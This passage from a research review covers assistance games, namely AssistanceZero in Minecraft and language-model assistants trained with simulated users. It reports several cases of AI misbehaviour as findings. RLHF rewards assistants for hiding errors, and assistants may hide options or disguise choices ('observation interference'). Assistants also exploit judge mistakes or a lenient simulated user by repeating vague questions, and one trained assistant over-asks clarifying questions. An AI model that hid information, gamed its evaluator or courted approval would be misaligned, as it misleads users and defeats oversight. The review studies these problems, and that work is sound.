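where the λs are weights. The first term trains the policy head to imitate the search, and the second trains the value head to predict the return. The third and fifth train the network to predict the house and the person's action. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator knows the right answers even though the assistant doesn't. The fourth term keeps predictions of the house close to those the network made when it collected the data, because the goal head tended to overfit to the latest houses. Without this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test, although the margins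 of error overlap. None of the five terms is a policy gradient.

### How strong the comparison is

AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human model's actions from 200 to 158, and together they completed more of the house. Removing the search at test time made no difference, because the policy head had learned to choose equally good actions without it. The advantage over PPO therefore doesn't come from extra computation at test time.

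However, AssistanceZero received more training than PPO. The published settings imply about 8.2 million steps of experience for AssistanceZero and 4.9 million for PPO, not counting the simulations AssistanceZero also ran. More steps alone probably wouldn't have fixed PPO's performance, because its policy had settled into building very little.

A more serious gap is that PPO's value head shared the policy's network and so didn't receive the target house as input. Giving the target to a separate value network wouldn't have biased the gradient, because the game fixes the house before the assistant acts, and that network could have predicted much of the noise in the returns. Laidlaw and colleagues report 21 combinations of PPO settings, but none includes this change. Their result is strong evidence that ordinary PPO fails on this game, but weaker evidence against policy gradients in general.

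AssistanceZero succeeds because of a kind of modularity, separating predicting the goal from choosing actions and giving each its own training signal. Its search receives a probability for every block and every human action, so it can account for uncertainty, whereas RLHF's policy stage receives only a score. The parts still share one network and train on the same rollouts, so developers can't finish one before starting the next as they can in RLHF.

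The result supports the general idea that dividing a learning problem makes it easier, and shows that assistance games can be divided. Laidlaw and colleagues reused a well-known algorithm, AlphaZero, and added two heads to it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that the resulting algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best assistant. Its search also relies on Minecraft's simple rules to compute the outcome of each pair of actions.

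### Eight models of a person

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person to build with. They recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half of these, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the target. The researchers then compared eight human models:

- two trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero;
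- three trained to imitate the recordings, using the solo episodes, the assisted episodes or both;
- three that combine each of these imitators with tree search, a method called piKL, which looks for actions that earn more reward but are still likely for a human.

The table shows how well four of them predicted the actions of people building alone, and how fast they built. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction.

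| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all episodes | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | | 42% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the actions people actually chose. The PPO model typically gives those actions a probability of about 1 in 200,000. It builds much faster than people do, and in a different way. The imitator predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it builds more slowly than people do. Adding search brings its speed close to that of real people and makes its predictions only slightly worse.

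Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models generally did best, and those trained with the two reinforcement learning models did worst. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that an assistant performs badly when its model of the person is bad.

### Tests with real people

The researchers used the piKL model trained on all 18 episodes for the final assistant. They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation, which resembles the supervised fine-tuning that comes before RLHF. The imitation-trained assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict a builder's actions without seeing the target, then learned to imitate the human helper in the recordings. With the piKL human model, it reduced the human's actions only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero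 reduced them to 179.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones itself.

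This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people. But the imitation-trained assistant was a fairly weak baseline because it had only nine episodes of human help to imitate, although the researchers searched 540 combinations of settings to make it as good as possible.

### Why there was no RLHF baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant with full RLHF. They explain that RLHF usually involves a single agent, while this game has two. People also compare language model responses that differ only in the last message, which in Minecraft would mean comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it's hard to judge whether moving left is better than moving up. They add that for language models, supervised fine-tuning alone often performs almost as well as RLHF.

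Even if single actions are hard to judge, people could still use the older form of RLHF and compare longer clips of an assistant helping to build a house, as they compared clips of Atari games in 2017. But even a perfect reward model would leave the policy stage with the same problem, because the assistant still couldn't see the house the person wants to build. PPO failed in this game even with the exact reward.

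A separate reward stage therefore probably wouldn't have been enough to make PPO work here. This favours the rival explanation that RLHF succeeds because its reinforcement learning problem is unusually easy.

### Do assistance games remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues, among others, argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the reward depends on the person's actual goal rather than their approval.

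*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) gives an example that supports this. An assistant can choose to turn on error messages before installing some software, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without messages, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With messages, the person runs it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas earlier work had shown that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding them.

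But Emmons and colleagues also proved that even an assistant that fully shares the person's goal sometimes has to interfere with what the person sees. They identify three reasons:

- **To pass on information.** An assistant that knows which versions of a program are compatible, but has no way to tell the person, may hide the others from a list.
- **To learn what the person wants.** An assistant may disguise a choice between two similar computers as a choice between two different kinds, because the answer will help it choose for the person later.
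- **To prevent mistakes.** An assistant may show a short summary instead of a full manual if the details would make errors more likely.

A numerical example illustrates the third reason. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The person chooses the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is how much better it seems. With the manual, the person knows the exact values and earns on average either 0.73 × 1 or 0.999 × 7, which averages 3.86. With the summary, the person knows only which setting is better, so v is the average value of 4, and the person earns on average 0.98 × 4 ≈ 3.93. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the exact values.

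Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Real users rarely know that policy, so the disguised choice in particular could easily mislead them. The first two reasons for interfering disappear if the person and the assistant can communicate freely, but real communication takes time and people can misunderstand it. Assistance games thus remove the incentive to win approval for bad work but leave some incentives to control what people see.

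### Applying the idea to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could turn conversations into assistance games. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, taken from a large collection. A language model would play a user who knows the task but doesn't reveal all of it at once. At the end, a second language model, also given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge.

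The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't help if the judge detected that the task wasn't done. However, an assistant may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the protection against deception depends on how accurate the judge is.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal, such as a document to write. To score a response, they simulated the next few turns of the conversation several ways and averaged the results:

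score(response) = E[task success + interactivity − cost of length]

Wu and colleagues included simulated future turns in the reward. A clarifying question has no immediate benefit, but it can score well because it leads to a better result two turns later. The policy stage again had a score for each response, so they tried several standard algorithms without having to redesign them.

| Training method | Documents (similarity to the target) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
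|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompt asking the model to be proactive | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring responses | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| DPO with new simulated conversations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

PPO did best on documents and code, and DPO did best on mathematics. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it had also learned to ask too often, and it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

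### Whether standard policy gradients are enough

Later projects mostly use GRPO on whole conversations. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train Qwen3 models on five kinds of task, such as planning a trip for someone with unstated preferences, and tested them on eight kinds. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.29 to 0.53, above GPT-4o's 0.44. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports that GRPO with two modifications from DAPO made agents better at asking for missing information and adapting to users' preferences.

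When Qian and colleagues used GRPO and gave each turn only its own immediate reward, training collapsed, because the model earned nothing in the turn when it asked a question that narrowed down the possibilities. Giving every turn in a conversation equal credit worked much better, especially when the conversation's total score favoured early progress. Models also improved more if they first learned from example conversations. Without this, they stopped improving early.

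These results suggest why policy gradients work better here than in Minecraft. A language model has already learned how to ask questions and what people typically want, while the Minecraft assistants apparently had to learn everything from scratch. The conversations in *UserRL* had at most 16 turns, compared with up to 1,500 steps in Minecraft. GRPO also compares several conversations about the same task, so its baseline reflects that task's difficulty even though the assistant can't see the whole task. PPO's value head lacked this information in Minecraft.

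*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that hidden information helps during training. The researchers trained a programming assistant that could question a simulated colleague for up to ten rounds before hidden tests checked its code. They first trained a critic to score each turn, then used DPO to train the assistant on those scores. The assistant solved 40.4% of tasks when the critic could see the reference solution and 31.2% when it couldn't. DPO on whole conversations, with no critic, reached 34.4%.

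Zhou and colleagues expected noise to be a problem for PPO and REINFORCE over many turns, but they didn't test either algorithm because they used a fixed set of recorded conversations. None of these projects tried a planner like AssistanceZero. Standard policy gradients are good enough to improve assistants in short conversations. It's unknown how much better a purpose-built method would do, or whether standard policy gradients would still work for tasks that take hundreds of turns.

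### The simulated user matters more than the algorithm

The closest test of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Suh, Raj and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with simulated users, whose hidden intentions came from real conversations and were visible to the judges. Only the simulated user varied. In one version, it was a language model prompted to act like a user. In another, it was the same model fine-tuned on what real users wrote in hundreds of thousands of chatbot conversations.

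In a study, 283 people wrote something with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained model, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58% against the untrained model and 57% against the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

The role-playing user had still produced large gains in training. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to each simulated user.

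| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user, so developers who test only with the simulator they trained on could miss the difference. A larger fine-tuned model produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model didn't. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft results fit this pattern, since their best human models also started from recordings of real people.

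Assistants can exploit a simulated user much as a policy exploits a reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent trained with a very cooperative simulated user. Whenever the agent asked a question like "Is there anything else to add?", the user revealed the next part of the task, so the agent learned to keep repeating vague questions. The researchers had to make the user stricter during training. Suh and colleagues warn that even a simulator based on real conversations can become unrealistic as the assistant changes, because the assistant steers conversations into situations that the training data didn't cover. They suggest collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator, which is also a standard remedy for an outdated reward model.

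Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. Qian and colleagues tested their models on a guessing game in which GPT-4o played the user and usually gave one-word answers such as "yes" or "maybe". When real people took that role, they gave fuller hints, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

Rewarding the assistant for success at a hidden task was supposed to discourage deception, but some of this work drops that reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead uses GRPO to train the assistant to maximise its average rating across the turns of a conversation. If the simulated user supplies those ratings, the assistant benefits from seeming helpful, as it does in RLHF.
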